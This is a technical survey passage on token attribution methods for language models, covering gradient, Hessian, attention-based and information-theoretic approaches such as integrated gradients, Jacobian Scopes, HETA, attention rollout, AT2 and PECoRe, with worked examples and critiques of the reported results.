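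### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, averages the gradient over a whole path. The path is a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, which represents the absence of information, to the real input $x$. For each coordinate $i$ the score is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

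and a token's score is usually the sum over the coordinates of its embedding. In the one-variable example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is one half, multiplied by a distance of 2, which gives the correct total of 1. In the two-sentence example, each sentence gets one half, the same as its Shapley value.

The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness, but this doesn't guarantee that the total is divided sensibly. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and an input of $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller value along the whole path, while the Shapley value gives each variable one half. They call the choice between these results somewhat subjective, but the score of zero for $x_2$ would mislead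 a user who wants to know which variables the output depends on, because setting $x_2$ to zero would also reduce the output to zero.

The baseline determines what the scores explain. For images, a black picture is a common choice. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest embeddings of all zeros, and they recommend checking that the model's score at the baseline is close to zero. If the output is the same at the baseline and the real input, there is no difference to divide up. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* gives the example of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$, with a baseline of $(-1, -1)$ and an input of $(0, 0)$. The output is zero along the whole path, so the scores are zero too, although raising $x_1$ to 2.1 would produce a positive output. Zero is a reasonable answer here because moving from this baseline to this input doesn't change the output, but the paper presents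 it as a failure of the method.

A zero baseline causes a more practical problem in language models. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) examined the gradients along the path for a prompt that led LLaMA-3.2 1B to predict "liberal". Near the baseline, every embedding is almost zero, unlike anything the model saw in training. The gradients there were large and concentrated on the first few positions, which they attribute to attention sinks. Halfway along the path, function words such as "and" often had the highest gradients. Averaging over the path included both effects and obscured "Columbia", which stood out when they used only the gradient at the real input.

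### Jacobian Scopes: three things to explain

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues work with $y$, the hidden state that produces the logits. The Jacobian $J_t = \partial y / \partial x_t$ is a matrix that describes how each entry of $y$ responds to each entry of a token's embedding. Computing all of it would take thousands of backward passes. They instead choose one direction $v$ in the space of hidden states and score each token by

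$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert v^\top J_t \rVert_2$$

This is the largest movement of $y$ along $v$, per unit of change in the token's embedding, that any very small change can cause. A single backward pass gives the score for every token. The choice of $v$ determines what the score explains:

- **Semantic Scope** explains one logit. The direction is the vector that the model multiplies by $y$ to get that logit, so the score is simply the length of the logit's gradient.
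- **Fisher Scope** explains the whole next-token distribution. The direction is the one in which a small movement of $y$ changes the distribution most.
- **Temperature Scope** explains how confident the model is. The direction is that of $y$ itself. Lengthening $y$ without turning it multiplies all the logits by the same factor, which concentrates probability on the leading tokens.

Fisher Scope takes its direction from information geometry, which studies distances between probability distributions. For a small movement $\delta$ of the hidden state, the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is approximately

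$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top F \delta, \qquad F = W^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^\top\big) W$$

where $p$ is the vector of next-token probabilities and $W$ is the matrix that turns $y$ into logits. There is no first-order term because KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has moved. Fisher Scope uses the leading eigenvector of $F$, the direction with the largest effect. On 1,000 passages, this direction accounted for about 37% of the total sensitivity on average. Using up to 256 directions hardly improved the results of a deletion test.

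The case studies applied the three scores to LLaMA-3.2 models. With Semantic Scope, the prediction "liberal" depended most on "Columbia", and "conservative" on "the South". In a prompt containing instructions, the prediction "truthful" was most sensitive to "deceive". The Fisher Scope results suggested that the model translated Dante in two ways. Its prediction of "world" depended mainly on "mondo", the literal equivalent. For a phrase with no word-for-word translation, many next words were plausible, and the influence was spread over several Italian words. A score for one logit would have explained only one arbitrary choice among the plausible next words.

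Temperature Scope suits number sequences, where the probabilities often form a bell curve over neighboring values and a longer $y$ makes the curve narrower. When the model continued a chaotic but patterned sequence, the most influential stretches were those that resembled the most recent numbers. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues interpret this as support for the idea that models forecast by copying the closest match in the context. For a random walk, later numbers generally had more influence, but some early ones also scored highly, which the researchers again attribute to an attention sink. These are individual examples, and the researchers did not remove the matching stretches to see whether the forecast changed.

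Fisher Scope was tested by deletion on 1,000 passages from each of two tasks, predicting the last word of a story and translating from German. The test replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct word. Fisher Scope matched or beat gradient times input and integrated gradients on both tasks for all six models, which had 1 to 4 billion parameters. Its advantage over gradient times input was small. On the story task with LLaMA-3.2 3B, for example, Fisher Scope scored 1.17, gradient times input 1.12, integrated gradients 0.67 and random deletion 0.23. Most of the improvement over random deletion therefore came from using a gradient at the real input.

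### Adding curvature

A first-order estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, measures how that rate itself changes, and gives a better estimate:

$$f(x + \delta) - f(x) \approx g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta$$

For 512 tokens with embeddings of 4,096 numbers each, the Hessian has more than four trillion entries, far too many to write down. But the formula needs only the product $H\delta$, called a Hessian-vector product. To compute it, software takes the dot product of the gradient with $\delta$ and differentiates the result.

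Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, used this correction to estimate the effect of replacing the output of one internal component, such as an attention head. The same mathematics applies to embeddings. They found that the error in the first-order estimate came mainly from how the rest of the network responded to the change, and almost none of it came from curvature at the component itself. Corrections that used only this local curvature made the estimates worse.

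Even with the second-order term, the estimate can be far too small. In the example of the confident model, the term raises the predicted drop in probability from 0.01 to 0.06, but the true drop is 0.96. On the flat part of a ReLU, the term adds nothing because the second derivative is also zero. Curvature helps only where the slope is changing, although *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* cites flat regions as a reason to measure it.

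Zhang and Wang suggest two remedies for large changes. The first is to split the change into several steps and recompute both terms at each one. If the function is smooth enough, the bound on the error shrinks with the square of the number of steps. With five steps, the method reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. The second remedy is a warning score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. A value near zero suggests the first-order estimate is reliable, and a value around one means the error may be as large as the estimate. For the confident model the ratio is about 5, so the score would flag the estimate as unreliable, even though a one-step correction would not fix it.

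### How HETA combines its scores

HETA, which Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues presented at the 2026 ICLR conference, combines curvature with attention and masking. To explain the prediction of token $x_T$, it scores each context token $x_i$ as follows:

1. **Attention-flow gate.** HETA uses attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights across layers, to trace routes from token $i$ to the position that makes the prediction. It weights these routes by the size of the vectors that the attention heads pass along. The resulting gate values $M_T[i]$ add up to one over all tokens.
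2. **Hessian sensitivity.** HETA draws a random vector $r$ with entries of $+1$ or $-1$ in the coordinates of token $i$ and zeros everywhere else. It computes the Hessian-vector product for the log-probability of $x_T$, keeps the entries for token $i$, and adds up their absolute values. The sensitivity $S_i$ is the average over several random vectors.
3. **Masking.** HETA masks token $i$ and computes the KL divergence $I_i$ between the original next-token distribution and the new one.
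4. **Combination.** The final score is

$$\text{Attr}(x_i \to x_T) = M_T[i]\,\big(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i\big)$$

with both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set to 0.5 in the main experiments.

Every part of the formula is zero or positive, so the score can't distinguish a token that supports the prediction from one that counts against it. The gate multiplies everything else, so a token with little attention flow gets a low score even if masking it changes the output a great deal. Step 2 changes token $i$ and reads the response for the same token, so the estimate leaves out the parts of the Hessian that describe how two tokens interact, although Pramanik and colleagues say the Hessian term captures these interactions.

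### A test with irrelevant stories

Pramanik and colleagues built a dataset of 2,000 paragraphs to test whether attribution methods find the relevant part of a context. Each paragraph starts with an excerpt from a story summary and continues with a science passage that contains the answer to a question. In one example, a woman returns to her village after a winter storm, and the next sentence explains that photosynthesis occurs mainly in leaves. The model is asked where photosynthesis takes place. Each attribution method then scores how much the parts of the context contributed to the first token of the answer.

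GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking each marked the words in the science passage that were needed for the answer, and the researchers kept the words that both had marked. Two human experts checked 200 paragraphs and found that about 93% of the kept words were correct. The kept words included about 88% of those the experts considered necessary.

The test metric, Dependent Sentence Attribution (DSA), is the share of attribution on the relevant words of the science passage minus the share on the story. The table shows results for four of the ten methods.

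| Model | HETA | ReAgent | ContextCite | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 4.80 | 3.60 | −0.12 | −0.34 |
| LLaMA-3.1 70B | 5.10 | 3.78 | −0.09 | −0.28 |
| Phi-3 14B | 4.25 | 3.35 | −0.18 | −0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 4.65 | 3.50 | −0.14 | −0.31 |

HETA's results, such as 4.80 for GPT-J, are impossible under the stated definition. The paper says that the attribution over each paragraph adds up to one, and HETA's scores are never negative. The result can therefore only range from −1 to 1, which it reaches when all the attribution is on the relevant words. If the figures were percentages, 4.80 would be a difference of only 0.048, but the paper doesn't mention rescaling in the main text or the appendix. *Can Linear Attributions Explain Nonlinear LLMs?*, an anonymous draft of the same work, has the same definition and the same numbers.

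In a separate test of HETA's parts on GPT-J, the Hessian term alone scored 2.97 and the masking term alone 2.74, but the two together without the gate scored 1.68. This is also hard to explain, because adding two non-negative scores and rescaling the sum should give each paragraph a result between the two separate ones, and the average should then fall between them too.

Even with a correctly scaled metric, this dataset would have problems. The story always comes first, so methods score higher if they favor recent tokens and lower if they give credit to an attention sink at the start. A model may also have learned in training that photosynthesis happens in leaves, so it may not have used the marked words.

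HETA's lead was much smaller on a standard deletion test with GPT-J. It scored 0.60, compared with 0.59 for a method called GiLOT and 0.52 for integrated gradients. These scores support a modest advantage over integrated gradients, but not the large gap in the table.

### What the computation costs

A plain gradient is the fastest of these methods to compute. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues measured 0.069 seconds for the forward pass on a short translation prompt and 0.027 seconds for the backward pass, which scores all the prompt's tokens. Integrated gradients repeats the gradient computation at each point on its path, 20 to 300 times according to Sundararajan and colleagues.

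Zhang and Wang estimate that a second-order correction for one token takes about three times as much computation as a single backward pass. Each token needs its own correction, so a 1,000-token context needs 1,000 of them, and measuring the interactions between all pairs of tokens would take on the order of a million. In *H-Sets* (2026), a second-order method took between 13 and about 120 times as long as its first-order counterpart on four image classifiers trained on ImageNet.

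HETA needs at least one Hessian-vector product and one masked forward pass for every token, so it takes more computation than leave-one-out. Yet Pramanik and colleagues report that HETA took only 455 seconds to process 1,000 examples of 512 tokens on GPT-J, or less than half a second each, using one NVIDIA A100. At that chip's peak speed, the 512 masked passes alone should take about ten seconds per example, or about five if the software reuses the computation for the text before each masked token. The paper reports the same 455 seconds for examples of 1,024 tokens. Its estimate that HETA takes about 1.4 times as long as simpler methods is therefore doubtful.

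These computational demands favor using gradients to decide which tokens to examine more closely. Zhang and Wang recommend computing first-order estimates for all tokens, using the warning score to find the unreliable estimates, and correcting only those. The warning score requires a Hessian-vector product for each token, so for a long context it may take less computation to delete the highest-ranked tokens and measure the effect directly. That would catch tokens whose gradients exaggerate their importance, but it would miss important tokens in flat regions, whose gradients are too small to rank them highly.

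## Attention weights and the decomposition of hidden states

Attention weights look like a ready-made attribution score because the model already computes them. A developer could average them over all heads and highlight the tokens with the largest averages, without deleting any tokens or running a backward pass.

However, the weights alone don't show how much each token contributes. They ignore the length of the vectors $x_j W$ they multiply, and a large weight on a short vector contributes little. They also don't show how large a head's update is compared with the vector the position already holds, which the residual connection carries from layer to layer. Because of relay, a large weight on a position may mainly bring in another token's content.

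### Attention sinks

Attention sinks are the clearest case of tokens that receive large attention weights but contribute little. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines sinks by this mismatch, so high attention alone does not make a token a sink. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token receives 52% of all attention (*From Attention to Activation*, 2024). *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that almost 80% of attention in Llama 405B goes to the beginning-of-text token for a typical prompt.

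Attention sinks, in which heads put a large share of their weight on the first token, depend little on the content of the text. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted the heads in which the first token's average weight exceeded 0.3. In LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads met this threshold on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens. Sinks appeared even in a Pythia model with 14 million parameters.

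Sinks arise partly because a head's weights must add up to one even when no token is relevant. When Gu and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters with a form of attention that lacks this constraint, no sinks appeared. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to an apostrophe when the previous token is one, and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-text token. That token's vector is the shortest, so the head then has little effect. They argue that sinks keep the information in different tokens from mixing too much. When they changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the hidden states if the beginning-of-text token was missing.

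Sinks may still carry some information, though. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that in five open models the sink's value vector (the vector a head draws from a token) was 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one, but pointed in an unusual direction. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites a recent argument that in models that process images and text, sinks hold global information that affects the output. Leaving the sink out of an attribution could therefore discard a small contribution.

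### Weighting by vector length

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, corrected for the length of the vectors. They score position $j$ by the length of what the head actually adds:

$$\lVert a_{ij}\, f(x_j) \rVert$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the vector at position $j$ after the head has transformed it. Suppose a head puts 80% of its weight on a sink whose transformed vector has length 0.1, and 20% on a name whose vector has length 1. The sink then contributes 0.08 and the name 0.20, although the name has only a quarter of the sink's weight.

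They applied the score to BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, on 992 Wikipedia passages. Punctuation and the markers that separate paragraphs received large weights but contributed little. For the separators, larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the two largely canceled out. BERT also used shorter vectors for common words, while its attention weights hardly varied with word frequency.

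In a second test, they used attention in a German-to-English translation model to work out which German word each English word came from. In the best layer, the error rate against human alignments was 29.8% with plain weights and 25.0% with the corrected score. Averaged over all layers, the error rates were 68.5% and 60.4%, so choosing the right layer mattered more than the correction. The correction also helped identify the best layer, which was the one with the largest average corrected score.

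The score measures a vector's length but not its direction, so two long vectors that point in opposite directions both get high scores even though they cancel out. The score also covers only one layer, so it can't trace information that reaches a token through other tokens over several layers.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back through all the layers to the input tokens. Both start by averaging the heads in each layer. They then account for the residual connection by assuming that half of each new vector comes from attention and half from the position's old vector:

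$$A = 0.5\,W_{\text{att}} + 0.5\,I$$

Here $W_{\text{att}}$ is the matrix of average attention weights and $I$ is the identity matrix, which connects each position to itself. Attention rollout multiplies the matrices of all the layers, $A_L \cdots A_2 A_1$. This multiplies the weights along each path from a token to a position and adds the resulting products over all paths.

Take three tokens and two layers. Position 1 can attend only to itself. The other positions have these weights:

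| | Weight on position 1 | Weight on position 2 | Weight on position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, position 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| Layer 1, position 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Layer 2, position 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | – |
| Layer 2, position 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Mixing in the residual connection gives

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

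The bottom row of $A_2 A_1$ shows where the final vector at position 3 came from:

$$0.4 \times (0.4,\ 0.6,\ 0) + 0.6 \times (0,\ 0.1,\ 0.9) = (0.16,\ 0.30,\ 0.54)$$

Position 3 never attends to token 1, but token 1 still gets a score of 0.16 because position 2 took in some information from token 1 in the first layer.

Attention flow treats the same weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow between a position and a token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, the maximum flow between position 3 and each token is 0.4 for token 1, 0.5 for token 2 and 0.6 for token 3. These values need not add up to one because the method computes each separately.

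Abnar and Zuidema trained a small six-layer model to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They compared each word's raw attention, rollout and flow scores with the effect of blanking out that word. At the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Rollout and flow had almost no advantage over raw attention in a pretrained model that judged the sentiment of movie reviews. There they compared the scores with gradients instead, and all three correlations were between 0.09 and 0.14.

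Neither method transfers well to models that generate text. The computation for attention flow grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so a text ten times as long takes about 10,000 times as much. Abnar and Zuidema also warn that both methods will favor early tokens in these models, because tokens can attend to earlier positions but not later ones.

Sinks make this bias worse. Suppose every later position gives 80% of its attention to the first token in every layer. Mixing in the residual connection reduces this to 40%, but the first token attends only to itself, so it keeps all the credit it receives. After 12 layers, rollout gives it 99.8% of the total. *AtMan* (2023) tested an adapted version of rollout on a generative model. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, this version had a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for AtMan's method, which manipulates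 attention and measures the change in the output.

Rollout also does not account for the lengths of the vectors or anything the feed-forward blocks do. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the hidden states change.

### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, replaced the weights with a measure of how much each incoming vector contributes to the total. If a hidden state $y$ is the sum of vectors $z_1, \dots, z_m$, then

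$$\text{importance}(z_j) = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_j)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k)}, \qquad \text{proximity}(z_j) = \max\big(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\ 0\big)$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. With single numbers in place of vectors, let the contributions be 3, 2 and −1, which add up to 4. Their proximities are 3, 2 and 0, so their importances are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The measure takes direction into account, unlike vector length, but it gives no credit to the −1, even though removing it would raise the total from 4 to 5. It can therefore miss a token that holds a prediction back.

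The method begins with the final hidden state at the position that makes the prediction. It scores every contribution to that vector, including what each head added from each earlier position, and keeps those that score above a threshold such as 0.04. It repeats this for each vector it kept until it reaches the input tokens, which produces a map of routes through the model.

Ferrando and Voita compared their method with activation patching, which replaces internal vectors with those from a contrasting prompt and measures the effect. On 50 examples, their method took 5 seconds and an automated patching method took 8 minutes. One test used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where GPT-2 Small should predict "Mary". The routes their method extracted included the attention heads that earlier researchers had found by patching, along with several heads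 that were active in nearly every sentence. Some of these have general-purpose functions, such as copying information from the previous token. They disappeared from the results when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the routes for sentences with three different names.

The routes therefore include everything that helped build the hidden state, whether or not it favored "Mary" over "John". *The Same But Different* (2024), which used both methods, notes that tracing routes tends to find larger and more generic sets of components than patching does. But tracing routes has the advantage of needing no contrasting prompt, and the choice of that prompt can change the result of patching. For example, in a task where GPT-2 had to complete a year so that it came after an earlier one, the heads for comparing numbers stood out when the contrasting prompt had a year ending in "00" but not when it ended in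 "01".

### Splitting the final hidden state by token

*Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) splits the final hidden state at every position into one vector for each token in the context and one leftover vector. These vectors always add up to the ordinary hidden state.

1. At the input, the vector at each position belongs entirely to the token there.
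2. In an attention block, the method uses the weights from the actual run. With the weights fixed, attention only multiplies and adds, so it can process each token's part separately.
3. Between blocks, the model rescales its vectors to a standard size. The method divides every part by the same number that the model used for the whole vector.
4. The feed-forward block contains a curved function, which the method replaces with its tangent line at the actual input. Each part is multiplied by the slope, and the constant term goes into the leftover vector.

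The logits at position $i$ are then a sum over tokens $k$ plus a leftover term:

$$z_i = \sum_{k \le i} z'_{i,k} + b_i$$

To drop a token, the method subtracts its contribution from the logits and applies softmax again, which gives a new next-token distribution. The score, $\Delta\mathrm{LP}$, is the resulting fall in the log-probability of the next word. For example, suppose only two next words are possible, with logits 3 and 1, so the first has a probability of 0.88. If an earlier token contributed 2 to the first logit and nothing to the second, dropping it leaves both logits at 1. The first word's probability falls to 0.50, and the score is 0.82 bits. A single forward pass gives the scores for all tokens, although it takes more computation than an ordinary pass.

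The parts add up exactly to the logits, but dropping one does not exactly reproduce the effect of deleting the token, because deletion would also change the attention weights, the rescaling and the slopes. Suppose an instruction makes a head attend to one name instead of another. The decomposition attributes the content that the head copies to the name and does not count the instruction's effect on where the head attends. Newer models such as Llama also have feed-forward blocks that multiply two vectors together, so splitting them requires a further choice about how to share the credit.

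Oh and Schuler applied the method to an OPT model with 125 million parameters and found that the scores correlated only weakly with attention weights and gradients. For each of 162,882 predicted words in news, conversations and other English text, they took the context word with the highest score and examined what predicted its score. The best predictor was collocation, the tendency of two words to occur together, as with "wedding" and "groom". A grammatical link between the words explained some of the remaining variation. Coreference, where both words refer to the same person or thing, added very little.

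They then checked whether the highest-scoring words were the ones that a linguist would pick:

| Relation to the predicted word | Highest-scoring words | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Any grammatical link | 56% | 29% |
| Adjective and noun | 83% | 36% |
| Determiner and noun | 52% | 37% |
| Any earlier mention of the same entity | 38% | 29% |
| Earlier mention, singular proper noun | 61% | 23% |
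| Earlier mention, personal pronoun | 27% | 37% |

The grammar baseline picks earlier words in the sentence at random, and the coreference baseline picks the most recent word of the same type. The method did well on proper nouns largely because texts repeat names word for word. It did worse than the baseline on pronouns, so the model's prediction of "she" did not seem to depend mainly on the woman's name. Grammar mattered most where the words often occur together, except that verbs and their direct objects matched in 70% of cases despite low collocation scores. The experiment covers only English, and a larger model might rely less on collocation.

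### Learning which heads to trust

Averaging attention over heads gives every head equal weight, although some are more informative than others. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example from a football report. Phi-3.5-mini wrote that a kicker had made field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head attended to those three distances in the report, while others attended to seemingly unrelated words. The average attention over all heads was highest for a seemingly arbitrary token.

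Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for each head $h$ in each layer $\ell$, and scores a source $s_i$ (a token, sentence or passage) by

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s_i)$$

Here $\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s_i)$ is the total weight that the head puts on the source, averaged over the response tokens. AT2 fits the coefficients on random ablations like those in ContextCite, with 32 versions of the context for each of 2,000 training examples. The fit makes the summed scores of the sources left in each ablated context track the log-odds of the original response as closely as possible. ContextCite needs new ablations for every response, but AT2 reuses the same coefficients.

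Tests of AT2 used Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on news summaries and three question-answering datasets. They measured how far the response's probability fell without the five highest-scoring sources, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random deletions. AT2 did about as well as ContextCite with many ablations, and better than gradients or average attention. It worked well even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Training AT2 on a general collection of instructions gave similar results to training it on the task itself.

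Training AT2 takes the equivalent of 64,000 forward passes. ContextCite would use the same number after 2,000 responses with 32 ablated versions per response, or after 250 responses with 256 versions. A developer with only a handful of responses to explain would therefore do better to run the ablations directly. Once trained, AT2 scores a response in less than half the time of a forward pass, or less than an eighth of the time of a backward pass.

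The accuracy tests somewhat favor AT2 and ContextCite because both learn from random deletions and most of the comparison measures the effects of deletions. Like ContextCite, AT2 has difficulty with repeated facts because it adds up a separate score for each source.

AT2 scores can also be used to improve answers. In HotpotQA, each question requires two passages and the rest are distractors. The researchers had the model answer once, kept only the highest-scoring passages, and asked again. Over 4,000 questions, this improved the answers more than pruning with average attention or with ContextCite at 32 versions. Scoring added less than one forward pass, but the model had to write its answer twice. This version of AT2 had been trained on other HotpotQA questions, which may have helped it score useful passages highly. The improvement shows that the scores are useful for filtering, but is weaker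 evidence that they identify what the first answer relied on.

### Whether attention explains anything

The dispute over attention began with models older than the transformers discussed here. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks that read a text word by word and then apply a single attention step. One network classified a movie review as negative, and its attention highlighted the word "waste". When Jain and Wallace substituted weights that highlighted "was", the prediction stayed the same. They concluded that a picture of the attention weights can't show which word was responsible for the prediction. The weights also correlated only weakly with other measures of word importance. On a large set of movie reviews, their rank correlation was about 0.30 with leave-one-out scores and 0.37 with gradients.

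The correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 in a simpler network that processed each word separately before the attention step. In the recurrent network, each position already contained information from the words around it, which is the same problem of indirect paths that rollout is meant to fix.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation. They also objected to testing the weights in isolation from the rest of the model. The alternative weights might leave one prediction unchanged but still poorly describe how the network handles its input. In one of their tests, such weights did worse than the weights the model had learned.

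*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions the point of the debate. It argues that researchers who want to find out which input tokens mattered should use methods designed for that purpose, such as gradients and deletion.

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) increased the attention that generative models place on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16% to 24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and the overall effect on an OPT model was close to zero. Models whose attention fell faster with distance were also not consistently worse at retrieving facts, which makes attention share a poor proxy for how well a model retains its prompt. But the intervention was small in absolute terms. In OPT it raised the average weight on these tokens from 0.0113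 to 0.0131, and the paper confirms the increase only at a distance of five tokens. The intervention also changed all heads in the same way, so it can't rule out that particular heads matter a great deal.

AT2 settles part of this dispute by showing that the weights of individual heads contain enough information to predict the effects of deletions, at least on the tasks tested, even when their average does not. There is also a practical reason to use attention, since AT2, once trained, is much faster than the other methods.

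But a head's attention weights can help predict the effect of deleting a token even if the head doesn't cause that effect. A head may attend to a name whose information reaches the output through another head or by relay. AT2 could still give the first head a large coefficient, because that head's weights show where the important name is. Changing those weights might then leave the output unchanged, as in Jain and Wallace's experiment, even if AT2's scores are accurate. The coefficients also apply only to the model they were fitted to, so a developer who switches models has to run the training ablations again.

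## Measuring context in bits

Researchers often express the effect of a context in bits. For one token, the pointwise information gain is the log ratio of its probability with the context to its probability without it:

$$\text{gain}(y) = \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid \text{with context})}{p(y \mid \text{without context})}$$

A gain of one bit means that the context doubled the token's probability. A negative gain means that it made the token less likely. The "context" can be any part of the input that the researcher removes, so for one deleted sentence this is the leave-one-out score in bits. Suppose only three words can come next:

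| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with the context | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability without it | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Gain in bits | 2 | −2 | −2 |

If the model writes the first word, the context contributed 2 bits. KL divergence averages the gains, weighting each word by its probability with the context:

$$0.8 \times 2 + 0.1 \times (-2) + 0.1 \times (-2) = 1.2 \text{ bits}$$

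Context length probing and HETA's masking step both use this average, which includes changes in the probabilities of words other than the written one. For example, masking a sentence might change the probabilities of three candidate words from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first word is the written one, its gain is zero, but the KL divergence is 0.6 bits.

Mutual information is the KL divergence averaged over all the contexts that might have occurred. Suppose the context in the table occurs a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, a different context occurs, in which the first word has a probability of 0 and the other two have 0.5 each. The average over both contexts is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, as in the table's second row. The KL divergence from this average is 1.2 bits for the table's context and 0.32 for the other, so the mutual information is $0.25 \times 1.2 + 0.75 \times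 0.32 = 0.54$ bits. This equals the drop in average entropy, from 1.52 to 0.98 bits. Mutual information therefore describes the whole set of contexts, not how much one of them contributed to one word.

A model's prediction with the context masked usually differs from the average of its predictions over all possible contexts. When it does, the average KL divergence between the unmasked and masked predictions is larger than the mutual information. The excess is the KL divergence between the averaged prediction and the masked one.

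### Finding the words that depend on context

PECoRe is a method that uses these measures to find which words in a translation depend on the preceding sentences. Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, give the example of a question about whether "they" are at the hotel. French has to use either "ils" or the feminine "elles", and only the context shows which is right. PECoRe works as follows:

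1. The model translates the question with the preceding sentences present and writes "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?"
2. PECoRe removes those sentences and feeds the model the same translation by teacher forcing. It compares the two next-token distributions at every token.
3. It marks the tokens where the difference is unusually large for that sentence, such as "elles". In the main tests, the threshold was one standard deviation above the sentence's average.
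4. For each marked token, it finds what the model would have written at that point without the context, here "ils".
5. It takes the gradient of a score that contrasts the two predictions, such as the difference in probability. The context tokens with the largest gradients are the cues.

Sarti and colleagues tested the method on 650 English-to-French translations in which people had marked the context-dependent words and their cues. KL divergence matched or beat the pointwise gain at finding the context-dependent words. (The paper's formula for the gain has a minus sign that would reverse the ranking.) The share of the total gradient that fell on the context did poorly, so a word can be sensitive to the context overall even when the context doesn't determine which word the model writes.

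Even a perfect measure would sometimes disagree with the human labels. The larger of two specialized translation models chose the right pronoun in 83% of a set of film subtitles, but it needed the context to do so in only 58%. In the other correct cases, a tendency such as defaulting to the masculine gave the right answer.

PECoRe can also find uses of context that nobody had labeled. In one sports report, a model translated a score of "26-00" as "26:00". PECoRe traced the colon to a kick-off time of "10:00" in the previous sentence.

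*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) adapts PECoRe to find which retrieved documents a model used for its answer. The method, MIRAGE, finds the answer tokens sensitive to the documents, then cites the documents that contain the strongest cues. It needs two forward passes, plus one backward pass for each sensitive token.

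MIRAGE agreed with 83% of human judgments about which documents supported 1,144 short answers in five languages. Tuning its threshold on 142 labeled examples raised agreement to 87%. An 11-billion-parameter model trained to check whether a text supports a statement reached 84% with machine translation into English and 68% without it.

On longer answers, MIRAGE's citations were better than the models' own, with F1 scores of 45.6 compared with 30.6 for Zephyr 7B, and 27.6 compared with 26.0 for LLaMA 2 7B. Qi and colleagues scored these citations with the support-checking model, so the scores are weak evidence of which documents influenced the answers.

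In an example from Qi and colleagues, Zephyr generated the statement that entering a code can prevent false alarms, but according to the retrieved document, the code stops a siren that has already gone off. MIRAGE cited no document, which they count as correct because the document doesn't support the statement. But if Zephyr based the statement on the document and got it wrong, the document was a contributive source that MIRAGE missed.

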